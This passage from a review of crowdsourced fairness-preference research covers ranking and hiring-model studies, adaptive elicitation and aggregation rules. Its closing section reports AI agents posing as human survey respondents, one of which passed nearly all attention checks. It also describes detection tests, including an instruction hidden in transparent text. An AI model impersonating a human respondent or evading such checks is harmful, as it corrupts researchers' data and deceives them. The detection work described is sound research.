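Participants in Alkhathlan and colleagues' experiment preferred rankings that put students in order of grades, even when this placed all four members of one group above all four of the other, the worst possible result on both fairness metrics, NDKL and ARP. The researchers also report a general preference for rankings that were fair by NDKL over those that were fair by ARP, but the NDKL rankings were often closer to grade order. With four students in each group, the two NDKL rankings changed the order of 3 and 6 pairs of students,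 while the two ARP rankings changed 7 and 8. The researchers give this closeness as the main reason for the preference, so the experiment can't show that anyone cared about what NDKL measures.

The racial labels mattered in some cases. In one version, six students had higher grades than the other two, and the ranking followed the grades. When the six were Black, 92% of participants rated the ranking on the fair half of the scale, but only 70% did when the six were White. Swapping the purple and yellow groups made no significant difference, so a researcher who asked only about abstract groups would have missed this effect.

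Participants also wrote 5,981 optional comments, about 12 each. Some objected that a student who had barely passed outranked students with grades in the mid-80s. Others accepted a student's social and economic background as a reason to adjust the ranking but wanted the committee to be open about it. Such comments can show the reasons behind judgements on a large scale, but researchers cannot ask the writers what they meant.

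The strong preference for grade order may be partly due to the set-up, because the scholarships were for merit and grades were the only evidence of merit on the screen. A ranking of eight people also can't show how a rule would work over thousands of cases.

People can make different choices even when they share the same principles. In *PreferenceNet* (2021), researchers gave people on the platform Cint the same simple definition of fairness and asked each of them 30 questions about how to apply it, and their answers differed. So two people who pick different hiring models may agree about what fairness is and disagree only about which model achieves it.

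### Letting each question depend on the last answer

In a fixed questionnaire, earlier answers settle many of the later questions. Someone who would not give up 4 points of accuracy for equal selection rates does not need to be asked about giving up 8 or 12. Adaptive methods use each answer to choose the next question.

The simplest adaptive method is binary search, which always asks about the middle of the remaining range. Suppose a person would give up somewhere between 0 and 16 percentage points of accuracy for equal selection rates. One run might go like this:

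| Would you give up… | Answer | The person's limit is between |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points? | Yes | 8 and 16 |
| 12 points? | No | 8 and 12 |
| 10 points? | Yes | 10 and 12 |
| 11 points? | No | 10 and 11 |

Each answer halves the range, so after *k* answers its width is 16/2ᵏ points. Four answers fix the limit to within one point, while asking about 1 point, then 2, then 3 and so on could take 15 questions. Seven answers would be enough for a range from 0 to 100.

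Simple binary search is fast, but it cannot correct a mistaken answer because it never returns to a range it has ruled out. If someone with a limit of 15 clicks "no" by mistake at the first question, truthful answers to the other three will put the limit between 7 and 8. With a 10% chance of a mistake on each question, about a third of people would make at least one in four answers (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). In practice, people probably make most mistakes when the offer is close to their limit, where a mistake affects the estimate least.

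*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a method that uses pairwise comparisons to estimate how much weight a person puts on fairness relative to predictive performance, so the person doesn't have to name or accept a figure. The weight could at first be anything from 0 to 1, and each answer narrows the range until it is as small as the researcher wants. The method assumes that a person has one favourite balance and likes options less the further they are from it. It also takes the measures of performance and fairness as already known, so it can find out, for example, how much equal selection rates matter to someone, but not whether that person would rather equalise something else.

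Nakao was using binary search with crowdworkers by 2022. Nakao and Yokota mention the study in one sentence as one of their crowdsourcing designs, but give no results. It is probably the 2022 work-in-progress paper that Yokota and Nakao cite. Judging by its title, that paper examines how crowdworkers' characteristics and the choice of fairness metric affect whether people see an AI system as fair.

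### Adaptive questions about scarce hospital beds

Most real choices involve more than one trade-off. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers how a hospital should allocate scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients, in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. The researchers used British data from April to July 2020 to simulate 25 policies. Participants saw how many years of life each policy would save, its overall survival rate, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed for each of six age groups.

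The method assumes that each person values a policy as a weighted sum of its features. At the start, any set of weights is possible. If someone prefers a policy that saves more years of life to one that gives the age groups more equal access, the program rules out weights that strongly favour equal access, with some allowance for mistakes. It then picks the next pair of policies so that even the least helpful answer would let it recommend a policy with the highest possible guaranteed value. The researchers computed the best next question in advance for all 29,523 sequences of answers that could come before the tenth question, so nobody had to wait.

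Each participant answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, in random order. The program recommended one policy based on each set of ten answers, and the participant then compared the two policies without knowing which set each came from. The researchers kept 193 of the 250 participants, and 155 of those expressed a preference. By the paper's figures, adaptive questioning did better, with 94 people preferring the policy from the adaptive questions and 61 (about two in five) preferring the one from the random questions.

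Johnston and colleagues also report that 128 of the 193 people gave a sequence of adaptive answers that nobody else gave, which they take as a sign of varied preferences. This is weak evidence, because ten questions with two possible answers allow 1,024 sequences. If all 193 people had answered by tossing a coin, about 160 of them would have had a unique sequence. The final question is better evidence, because people's preferred policies were spread across many of the 25.

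The sample was mostly young, White and educated, and a surprisingly high 49% said they worked in healthcare. People took an average of 6.5 minutes to complete the whole questionnaire, which is less than 20 seconds for each comparison, and each comparison contained 28 figures.

A weighted sum also can't represent every moral view. Someone may insist that no age group's chance of a bed should fall below some minimum, no matter how many more people die as a result. A weighted sum can't represent that view because a large enough gain elsewhere always makes up for a loss.

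### Correcting a model through an interface

Participants can also work on a model directly. In earlier work, Nakao and others designed an interface for this in workshops with members of the public, then tested it by crowdsourcing. It showed people why a model had made its loan decisions and let them change how much each fact about an applicant counted. Nakao and Yokota report that cultural differences helped explain how people from different countries judged and adjusted the model.

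In the first of two studies in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023), 58 Prolific members without a background in AI had 20 minutes to examine a model's decisions on 1,000 loan applications. They could mark any decision as fair or unfair and use sliders to change the weight of facts such as income or age. If a participant marked a decision as unfair, the researchers reversed its outcome and added the case to the training data. They retrained the model with everyone's corrections together, to get a shared model, and also with each person's corrections separately.

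In the first study, participants did not see the effects of their corrections. In the second, the model retrained while the 66 participants worked. They could see how its accuracy and group fairness changed, and could undo their last correction. The table below gives the disparate impact ratio for the shared models. The first study tested three ways of using the corrections, and the second tested two.

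| Groups compared by | Study 1: before | Study 1: after | Study 2: before | Study 2: after, decisions only | Study 2: after, decisions and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.65 | 0.66–0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

In the first study, every ratio rose slightly, while accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points. In the second, most ratios fell, although participants could see the effect of their own corrections. Taka and colleagues describe the changes for gender as slight enough for the model to remain fair, but the ratio dropped below the 0.8 threshold with weights included.

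The cause of these changes is unclear. The second study tested its models on only 1,000 applications, compared with 30,000 in the first, so chance had more influence. Taka and colleagues also compared the retrained models with the originals, not with models retrained on random corrections, which might have shifted the ratios by similar amounts.

Many participants were not aiming for equal selection rates, so a lower ratio does not mean that they failed. Before starting the second study, 31 of the 66 said that fairness meant treating people the same whether or not the law protects them. Another 25 wanted no protected group to be disproportionately disadvantaged, and 9 wanted similar treatment for similar people. In the first study, the weight most participants changed was for owning a car, which they reduced by 63% on average. Those who changed the weight for income roughly quadrupled it.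 They may have been judging whether applicants could afford the loan.

A participant who calls a rejection unfair may mean that the applicant would have repaid, that the bank used an irrelevant fact, or that a similar applicant got a loan, but retraining treats all of these as a wrong outcome in the data. Despite this weakness, the format lets people act on facts that ordinary fairness metrics leave out.

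In the second study, 21 people found the interface complex or confusing, and 17 complained of too much information or too little time. All participants saw the applications in the same order, so many corrected the same cases, sometimes in opposite directions.

### Choosing how developers build the model

Before there is a model to judge, developers decide whose records to include, which facts the model may use, and how to test the result. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) put eight such choices to the public, using the example of a model that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. An agency might use the predictions to decide which communities need an information campaign.

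Four choices concerned the model itself:

- which of nine racial and ethnic groups to include in the training data
- whether to leave out race, sex or both as inputs
- whether to group incomes into bands
- whether to use a simple model or a more complex one

Nine groups allow 2⁹ − 1 = 511 selections of at least one group. With four options for the inputs, four for income and two for the type of model, that makes 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 possible models. The other four choices concerned how to test the model and allowed 48 ways of testing each one. Simson and colleagues built and tested every combination. The unfairness they measured ranged from 0 to 1, largely because of the different ways of testing, so a developer can make a model look much fairer or less fair by choosing the test.

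The 517 participants were unpaid visitors to a website about music. They had come to play a game in which they guessed whether AI had composed a piece, and the eight choices were an extra. Only 375 of 1,403 sessions reached the end, and many people left the choices blank. For each choice, fewer than 10% ticked a box saying they didn't understand it.

About half of the participants kept all nine groups in the data, which is better practice than in much published research, where analysts often drop smaller groups. The second most common selection kept only White people. Simson and colleagues treat this result with caution because White was the first group on the list, so some participants may have simply ticked the first box.

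Votes on the definition of fairness split almost equally between two options. One was to compare groups by sensitivity, the share of insured people whom the model recognises as insured. This comparison is close to the equal opportunity ratio. The other was to compare them by precision, the share of people labelled as insured who really are. If precision is low for a group, many of its uninsured members miss out on the campaign. The even split could mean that the public is deeply divided, or that many people guessed, since guesses between two options also split evenly.

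The most popular model was among the best available at combining accuracy with fairness between groups. This is encouraging, but participants could not have been aiming for that model, because they did not see the results of their choices. They also had to take the system's purpose as given, though they could suggest alternatives to the options for each step, and a few wrote detailed ones.

### What separate answers make possible

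Lima and colleagues could compare four descriptions of an algorithm because each participant read only one and nobody discussed it with the others. People in a workshop all hear the same version and influence one another, so researchers would have to randomly assign whole workshops to versions. The study had 12 versions for each domain, counting the paragraphs about injustice, with about 50 people per version. Running even five workshops per version would require 60 workshops for hiring alone. The strongest argument for platforms may be that they let researchers test how the question itself, including its wording and charts, affects the answers, though Nakao and Yokota don't make this argument.

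Comparing subgroups also takes many participants, and a study with hundreds can still have too few in each subgroup. About a third of Lima and colleagues' participants did not identify as White. Splitting them between two domains and four descriptions left about 49 people for each description. There would have been only about 21 Black participants for each, so the researchers combined everyone who did not identify as White into one group. The finding about race in bail decisions may not hold for each of the groups it combines.

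Adaptive questions and personal models add an estimate for each individual, which matters when an average would mislead. If three people would give up at most 2, 3 and 13 points of accuracy for equal selection rates, their average limit is 6 points, but two of them would reject a model that gave up 6. Knowing each person's limit makes it possible to count how many would accept any given compromise. A single rating from each person, such as 4 out of 6, does not provide that count.

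### Where the findings agree and where they depend on the domain

Across several tasks, participants favoured equal treatment of similarly qualified people over equal results for groups. Lima and colleagues' participants preferred the algorithm that ignored group membership, and Alkhathlan and colleagues' participants preferred ordering by grade. The most common idea of fairness in Taka and colleagues' second study was treating people the same. Similarly, nobody in the small study by Luo and colleagues ranked equal approval rates first.

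If the same holds for the ten job applicants, opinions of Model 2 would probably depend on whether the two extra Black applicants it selects are really less qualified. Tong and colleagues' results also suggest that people's views of a gap depend on what they think caused it.

Other findings seem to change with the domain. Lima and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that people judging loans prefer decisions that reflect how likely each applicant is to repay, while people judging bail prefer equal rates of false positives across groups. Opinions about using race also vary. Respondents in the bail study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues rated it the least fair input, but in Simson and colleagues' study the most common set of choices, by a narrow margin, kept both race and sex in the model. People may reasonably think it worse to use race when deciding whether to jail someone than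 when deciding whom to offer information about insurance.

However, the studies being compared differ in several ways. The bail respondents were Prolific members who rated one input at a time, while the insurance participants were visitors to a music website who read about the trade-offs and then chose from a list. The difference in participants or the difference in task could explain the result.

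Lima and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the domain, because they used nearly the same text for hiring and bail. They found a significant effect of politics in hiring but not in bail, and of race in bail but not in hiring. This contrast is not firm evidence that the domain matters, because an effect can be significant in one experiment and not in another without differing much between them. In the bail experiment too, liberals tended to favour the affirmative algorithm more. The two samples also differed slightly in age and politics. To test the effect of the domain properly, researchers would need to assign participants at random to hiring or bail within one experiment and compare the two directly.

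## A study of 837 crowdworkers choosing between hiring models

Yokota and Nakao wanted to learn how people weigh competing metrics so that developers could consider those preferences when evaluating models. They collected data on Mechanical Turk from 20 to 23 December 2022. They recruited workers in the United States who had completed at least 500 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 95%, and paid them $2.42 each, the federal minimum wage for 20 minutes.

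In an earlier study from 2022, about a tool that predicts reoffending, the same two researchers randomly assigned each of 739 crowdworkers one of four stakeholder roles and asked them to rank five models. Each group's priorities fitted its role, and telling participants about the other three stakeholders did not change the rankings. But the participants were answering in assigned roles, so the survey mainly showed that crowdworkers can work out what someone in a given role would want. In the hiring study, participants answered as themselves, and the researchers then looked for groups with similar preferences.

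### From twenty choices to seven weights

Each participant read that AI systems help employers by predicting which applicants are likely to be hired. They then saw 20 tables of ten applicants each. The tables gave every applicant's race (Black or White), expertise (high or low), actual result (hired or not) and two models' predictions. For each table, the participant picked the better model.

Both models were fictional. The researchers made their predictions match the actual result for eight of the ten applicants and gave them opposite predictions for the other two, chosen at random. They highlighted those two rows in yellow so that participants did not have to search for them.

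The researchers scored every model on seven metrics. The table below gives the scores for the two models in the ten-applicant example.

| Metric | What it measures | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of predictions that match the record | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Sensitivity | Share of hired applicants whom the model selects | 0.83 | 1 |
| Specificity | Share of rejected applicants whom the model also rejects | 1 | 0.5 |
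| Precision | Share of selected applicants whom the employer had hired | 1 | 0.75 |
| Disparate impact ratio | Black selection rate divided by White rate | 0.25 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity ratio | The same, among hired applicants only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Individual fairness (their formula) | High-expertise applicants selected, out of all applicants | 0.5 | 0.6 |

To work out how much each metric mattered to a person, they used a discrete choice model, a statistical method for inferring what people value from what they choose. It assumes that a model's value to someone is a weighted sum of its scores, plus a random element for everything the scores leave out. If *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the two weighted sums, the chance of choosing Model 1 is

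1 / (1 + e^−(*V*₁ − *V*₂)).

When the sums are equal, the chance is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as Model 1 pulls ahead.

Suppose someone gives accuracy a weight of 10, the disparate impact ratio a weight of 1, and everything else 0. Model 1 gains 10 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 1 for accuracy and loses 1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75 for disparate impact. The difference is 0.25, so this person has a 56% chance of choosing Model 1. With a weight of 2 on disparate impact, the difference is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the chance falls to 38%. The person is evenly torn at a weight of about 1.33. (These two models differ on three applicants, so the pair could not have appeared in the study, but the calculation is the same.)

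The researchers used each person's 20 choices to estimate the seven weights in the formula. For any set of weights, the formula gives the probability of each choice, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence. A computer searched for the weights that made this probability as high as possible.

### Five clusters

Yokota and Nakao then grouped people with similar weights using k-means clustering. The method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The researchers chose five clusters because a sixth would have made the groups only slightly tighter.

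| Cluster | People | Favoured | Gave low or negative weight to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | Specificity | Precision |
| B | 368 | Precision | Specificity |
| C | 41 | Equal opportunity ratio, individual fairness | Disparate impact ratio |
| D | 29 | Nothing clearly | Accuracy, specificity, sensitivity, equal opportunity ratio, individual fairness |
| E | 22 | Disparate impact ratio, specificity | Equal opportunity ratio, sensitivity |

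(The paper's discussion swaps A and B at one point. The table follows its results.)

Clusters A and B contain 89% of the sample, and neither showed a clear preference on any fairness metric. Yokota and Nakao conclude that most people care more about performance than fairness, and suggest that developers may need to explain to these people why fairness matters. They describe the three small clusters as minorities who are generally concerned with fairness.

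That description does not suit cluster D, because a negative weight means that someone tends to choose the model with the lower score, not that they are indifferent to it. If the weights are taken at face value, these 29 people favoured models that made more mistakes and passed over more qualified applicants. Yokota and Nakao suggest that they may have thought race and expertise were too narrow a basis for hiring. They may also have misread the tables or clicked without reading.

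### How much the weights can show

Twenty answers are very few for estimating seven weights, and even one weight would be uncertain. Someone with a 62% chance of choosing the fairer model each time would usually choose it between 8 and 16 times in 20, and choosing it only 8 times would suggest a preference for the less fair model.

People who answer consistently cause a different problem. If some set of weights correctly predicts all 20 of a person's choices, doubling the weights predicts them with more confidence, so the estimated weights can grow without limit. Yokota and Nakao appear to have dealt with differences in scale by dividing each person's weights by the largest, so that everyone's strongest weight became 1 or −1. But this would also make a participant who chose at random seem to have one strong preference.

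Several of the metrics also overlap. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many applicants the employer hired and rejected. If every table had six hired and four rejected applicants, a weight of 10 on accuracy would have the same effect as weights of 6 on sensitivity and 4 on specificity, and no number of answers could distinguish the two. The researchers randomised the tables, so the number of hired applicants presumably varied, which would make the weights possible to separate, though still hard.

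The overlap between precision and specificity matters most for the two large clusters, because the main division in the results is between 377 people who supposedly favour one and 368 who supposedly favour the other. As the researchers describe their tables, a model could lose precision only by selecting someone the employer had rejected, which also lowers specificity. The model with higher precision therefore always had higher specificity too, so participants never had to choose between the two.

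The calculation can separate these weights only because the sizes of the two gaps vary from table to table, and few people clicking through 20 tables would respond to such a fine distinction. When two scores rise and fall together, the analysis can estimate their combined effect much more accurately than each score's share, and a few stray answers can push one weight up and the other down. This would tend to produce two groups of similar size with opposite patterns of weights, which is what the study found. The two clusters also hardly differed in age, income, race or politics. The division may well be noise. Running the same analysis on randomly generated answers would be a good test, but Yokota and Nakao don't report doing this.

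Their formula also treats a higher disparate impact ratio as better (or worse) without limit, although a ratio of 1 means equal selection rates. If a model selects four of five Black applicants and two of five White applicants, the ratio is 2, and the formula implies that anyone with a positive weight on the metric prefers this to equal rates. Someone who always wants equal rates would choose a ratio of 1 over either 0.5 or 2. The formula counts the first choice as support for the metric and the second as opposition, so this person's estimated weight may end up near zero.

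Because the tables were filled at random, ratios above 1 were probably common. Some of the people who seemed to have no preference about fairness may therefore have had a firm one that the formula could not represent. The equal opportunity ratio has the same flaw. The researchers could fix both by measuring how far each ratio is from 1, using the answers they already have. Until someone does this, the claim that 89% of people care only about performance is not well supported.

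### Traits that rest on a handful of people

To see who belonged to each cluster, Yokota and Nakao calculated lift, the share of a cluster with a given trait divided by the share of the whole sample with that trait. A lift of 1 means no association. They counted lifts above 1.25 as high and those below 0.75 as low.

The lift for non-White participants is 1.65 in cluster E and 1.88 in cluster D, but these figures come from only four people out of 22 and six out of 29. If race were unrelated to cluster membership, a group of 22 would include four or more non-White people about 22% of the time, and a group of 29 would include six or more about 9% of the time.

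Two other associations are harder to dismiss. In cluster E, 14 of the 22 participants earned at least $75,000, compared with a third of the sample. In cluster C, 23 of the 41 had programmed for more than five years, compared with 35% of the sample. Each has less than a 1% chance of arising by luck alone, but eight traits and three small clusters allow 24 comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would look this strong by luck. Both would be worth testing on new participants.

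Yokota and Nakao call for caution about cluster E because it contains only 14 people. They still advise organisations to recruit evaluators with varied incomes and programming experience, arguing that people who value group fairness tend to earn more. Varied recruitment is sensible anyway, but this argument for it relies on that cluster.

### Who the 837 were

The researchers received 1,100 responses and removed 263, or 24%. Of these, 189 had failed attention checks, 38 had contradicted themselves, 22 looked like bots and 14 had not finished. The remaining 837 participants were 89% White and 67% male, and 62% were aged 25 to 34. All had jobs, so the study included no unemployed job seekers, even though it was about job matching. Only about 26 participants were Black, although the fairness metrics measured the treatment of Black applicants.

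The paper also counts 443 participants as employers. That equals the number of managers and self-employed people combined, so the label probably covers many people who have never decided whom to hire.

Surprisingly, 94.8% of participants said they had helped to develop at least one machine learning model, although the study did not recruit for this experience. This may be true, since Mechanical Turk attracted people who were comfortable with computers, this sample was well educated, and 297 participants reported more than five years of programming. Some may also have counted labelling data, a common job on the platform, as helping to develop a model.

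Other details suggest careless or false answers. More participants called themselves Native American or Alaska Native (4.2%) than African American (3.1%), although African Americans are by far the larger group in the United States. When Johnston and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers about hospital beds, 49% said they worked in healthcare. Perhaps some workers claim whatever experience they think researchers want, in the hope of qualifying or being invited back. The average completion time was 18.2 minutes, with a standard deviation of 34.5, so a few very long sessions must have raised the average and many people probably finished much faster.

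It seems more likely that some crowdworkers read the question loosely and others made false claims than that almost all of them build models, but the published figures can't show how many did each. Either explanation weakens the study. If the answers are true, the results describe people who build models, and Yokota and Nakao acknowledge that others might find the tables harder to interpret and show less clear patterns. If many answers are false, the 20 choices made by the same people are also in doubt, even though they passed the checks.

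### The same hours, spent differently

At 18.2 minutes each, the 837 participants spent about 254 hours on the study in total, slightly more than the 220 hours spent by the 44 participants in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops. But the platform required much less staff time and much smaller payments per person.

Those 254 hours produced 16,740 choices but no reasons for them. Yokota and Nakao say they need qualitative research to understand why people chose as they did. They can only guess what the workers in cluster D wanted, because there was no facilitator to ask them.

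The study could also have asked 279 people 60 questions each instead of asking 837 people 20 each. This would have taken about as many hours in total and given a much firmer estimate of each person's weights, though tired participants might have answered less carefully. Using the same 20 questions to estimate only two or three weights would also have made the estimates firmer. Because the researchers chose many people and many metrics, they got a large sample of very uncertain individual estimates.

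### What averaging does to small groups

Even with accurate weights, an employer would have to combine them. The simplest way is to average everyone's weights and choose the model with the highest score. Suppose the 22 people in cluster E each gave the disparate impact ratio a weight of 1 and everyone else gave it 0. The average weight would be 22/837, or about 0.03, and would hardly ever affect a decision.

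Averaging also cancels out opposing views. If the 41 people in cluster C gave the equal opportunity ratio a weight of 1, the 51 in D and E gave it −1, and everyone else gave it 0, the average would be −0.01. The two large clusters' opposite views on specificity would similarly average out to about 0.01. Recruiting a few dozen different people could reverse these averages. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging could push minorities aside if the majority ignores fairness metrics.

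The idea of merging people's weights has been influential since *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied it to the Moral Machine. This website showed people a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. The site had collected over 18 million pairwise comparisons from 1.3 million people, an average of 14 each. The researchers proposed learning each person's weights and combining them into a single model for the car to use.

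They cite the argument that aggregation can cancel out moral mistakes peculiar to individuals. This is an advantage when people broadly agree and their answers are noisy. But averaging also cancels out sincere minority views, because it treats them the same way as mistakes.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how much a minority loses. They imagined two groups, each with one set of weights shared by all its members, and treated each set as an arrow. The groups agree about every pair of options when the arrows point the same way, disagree about roughly half the pairs when the arrows are 90 degrees apart, and disagree about all of them at 180 degrees. The table below applies their method to a minority of 30%.

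| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins under averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins least when disagreement is greatest, which is when it most needs protection.

The outcome is worse if people answer strategically. Whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate its own in the opposite direction until the average exactly matches what it wants. Feffer and colleagues proved that in any stable outcome, where neither side can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. No stable outcome exists if the groups have nearly opposite views and are nearly equal in size.

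Members of a group could exaggerate their answers strategically without coordinating, but they would need to know how large the groups are and roughly where the average will end up. Crowdworkers paid $2.42 to judge an imaginary employer don't know this and have little reason to exaggerate. Recruiters and job seekers who expect a real model to follow their answers might have both the knowledge and the motive. Researchers have the best reason to ask the people with the greatest stake in a decision, but those people are also the most likely to distort their answers.

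### Rules that give minorities a share

Feffer and colleagues considered two other ways to combine weights. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate in their two-group case, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one person drawn at random gives nobody a reason to lie, and each group's chance of being chosen is proportional to its size. But if an employer draws once and keeps the model for years, one person's views decide thousands of applications. Cluster E would have a 2.6% chance of supplying that person.

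One reply is to share out decisions over time. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) address the problem that a group of 51% who always agree will win every vote. They studied voting rules under which a group with 20% of the votes that always agrees should get its way in about 20% of the decisions. To test the rules, they trained a separate model on each country's Moral Machine answers and let the models vote on new dilemmas. The outcomes were much fairer between countries than those of one model trained on everyone's answers, unless the countries already agreed closely.

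This works well for a university department that hires every year and wants to cover its members' research interests, which is one of the paper's examples. It is less suitable for screening applicants, because rules that are fair to the voters may be unfair to the applicants. If the employer follows the majority's weights on Monday and the minority's on Tuesday, two people with identical files may get different answers, which violates the principle of treating similar people similarly.

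Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, found a rule that keeps the same weights for every decision. They average the angles between the arrows instead of the weights. In the example with a 30% minority, the combined arrow sits 30% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, so the minority wins 30% of disputes in every row of the table. They also proved that, with any number of groups, the combined ranking will in the long run agree with each group on a share of all pairs at least as large as the group's share of the population.

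The proof assumes that the options are spread evenly in all directions, which is unlikely for job applicants, whose education, experience and skills tend to be correlated. The rule still did well when Baharav and colleagues relaxed this assumption in experiments. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it counts pairs on which everybody agrees. Ordinary averaging meets that standard for the 30% minority when the groups are 90 degrees apart, since the result matches the minority's view on 63% of all pairs. It fails only when the groups are much further apart.

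Baharav and colleagues then tried several rules on real answers about self-driving cars, kidney transplants and food donations. People's weights were fairly similar, and the rules gave nearly the same results. The results differed clearly only when the researchers kept just the two features on which people disagreed most. In the kidney data, from 404 people, ordinary averaging then gave the worst-off person less than a third of the agreement they were entitled to, while the new rule gave more than three times what they were entitled to.

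But one person's entitlement among 404 is only 1/404, so three times that is still less than 1% of all pairs. The guarantee protects a group only if its members have exactly the same weights. If the 22 people in cluster E differ even slightly, each is entitled to 1/837, but the group isn't guaranteed 22/837. In the kidney data, a rule that rebalanced influence within each batch of ten options did far better, giving the worst-off person agreement on about 19% of pairs. However, that rule gives up the fixed weights that make decisions consistent.

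All these rules divide influence across many decisions. An employer who picks Model 1 or Model 2 once, then uses it on every applicant, makes only one decision, so one side loses entirely unless a developer can build a third model that both sides can tolerate.

For a single decision, the employer could multiply people's satisfaction levels instead of adding them, which favours options that leave nobody badly off. Suppose one model satisfies three people at levels of 9, 9 and 1, and a compromise satisfies each of them at 6. The first model has the higher sum, 19 to 18, but the compromise has the higher product, 216 to 81. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) reports that people find multiplying more intuitive. The two methods disagreed in only 89 of 12,600 cases based on the Moral Machine.

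Yokota and Nakao have since built a tool that requires such a rule, described in *Stakeholder Participation in AI Auditing* (2025). Loan officers, credit card users and auditors mark a model's decisions, and the tool infers each group's weights and selects the model that best matches all of them combined. Yokota and Nakao warn that minority views may be overshadowed, and they plan to compare majority voting, weighted scoring and prioritizing particular groups. The first two could still leave cluster E with almost no influence. The third could protect it, but someone would have to decide which groups deserve priority, and there is no obvious reason to choose a cluster found by computer.

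An aggregation rule cannot correct inaccurate weights. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people would allocate kidneys, makes this point about models of individual preferences that do not match how people decide. If the division between clusters A and B is mostly noise, an employer who gave each cluster its proportional share would be dividing power between groups whose preferences do not really differ.

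## Whether an online answer shows what a person prefers

When a crowdworker clicks "Model 2", the researcher records a preference for Model 2. That record is correct only if a person gave the answer, paid attention, understood the question, and would answer the same way on another day or if a real decision depended on it. These conditions are separate from selection bias because they could fail even if the platform's members matched the population.

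### Answers written by machines

A crowdworker can paste a question into a chatbot and paste back the reply, or an AI agent, a program that operates a web browser by itself, can fill in the whole survey. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes these as two ends of a continuum, because people can delegate any amount in between.

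For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid people on two platforms in July and August 2025 to complete a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, and recorded what they typed and pasted. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%). Some of the people flagged may have written their own answers in another program first. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific, about 9% of 928 participants, also based on keystrokes recorded in mid-2025.

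A newer worry is that AI agents may be answering surveys in place of people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, showed that an AI respondent could pass 99.8% of standard attention checks. To find out whether agents were actually taking surveys, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried 12 detection tests on agents and on 211 people they watched in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people almost never did. One of these looks for unnatural typing, and another hides an instruction in transparent text that only a machine would read. They then surveyed members of seven platforms.

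| Respondents | Number | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

Some of those who failed were ordinary people. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of humans, the share of agents on Prolific was

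(6.0 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4) ≈ 3.7%.

The true share may be lower, because people at home can also fail by looking up answers or pasting text. The difference between Prolific participants and people tested in person was small enough to be due to chance.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* gives lower figures. Among 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms, it found agents in 11–16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less from every other platform. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific paid for the study and employs two of its authors. Westwood, who declined to take part, objected that outsiders cannot check the detector because Prolific has not released it. But the study by Zhang and colleagues, whose tests are public, also found Prolific's data among the cleanest and Mechanical Turk's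 much worse.

Suppose people are evenly split between the two hiring models and every agent picks Model 2. If agents make up 4% of the sample, the survey will show 52% support for Model 2. If they make up 40%, it will show 70%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar shift when they asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 among Mechanical Turk respondents and 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. This is an extreme case, since people who send an agent to do a survey presumably approve of doing so.

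Machine-written answers are unlikely to explain the odd results in the hiring study, because Yokota and Nakao collected their data in December 2022, only three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Anyone who repeats the study now has to plan for machine-written answers.

### How well detection works

*What are authenticity checks?* describes two automatic checks that Prolific offers researchers. One looks for signs of chatbot use, such as switching tabs or pasting, but works only on free-text questions. The other looks for agents and scripts on questions of any type.

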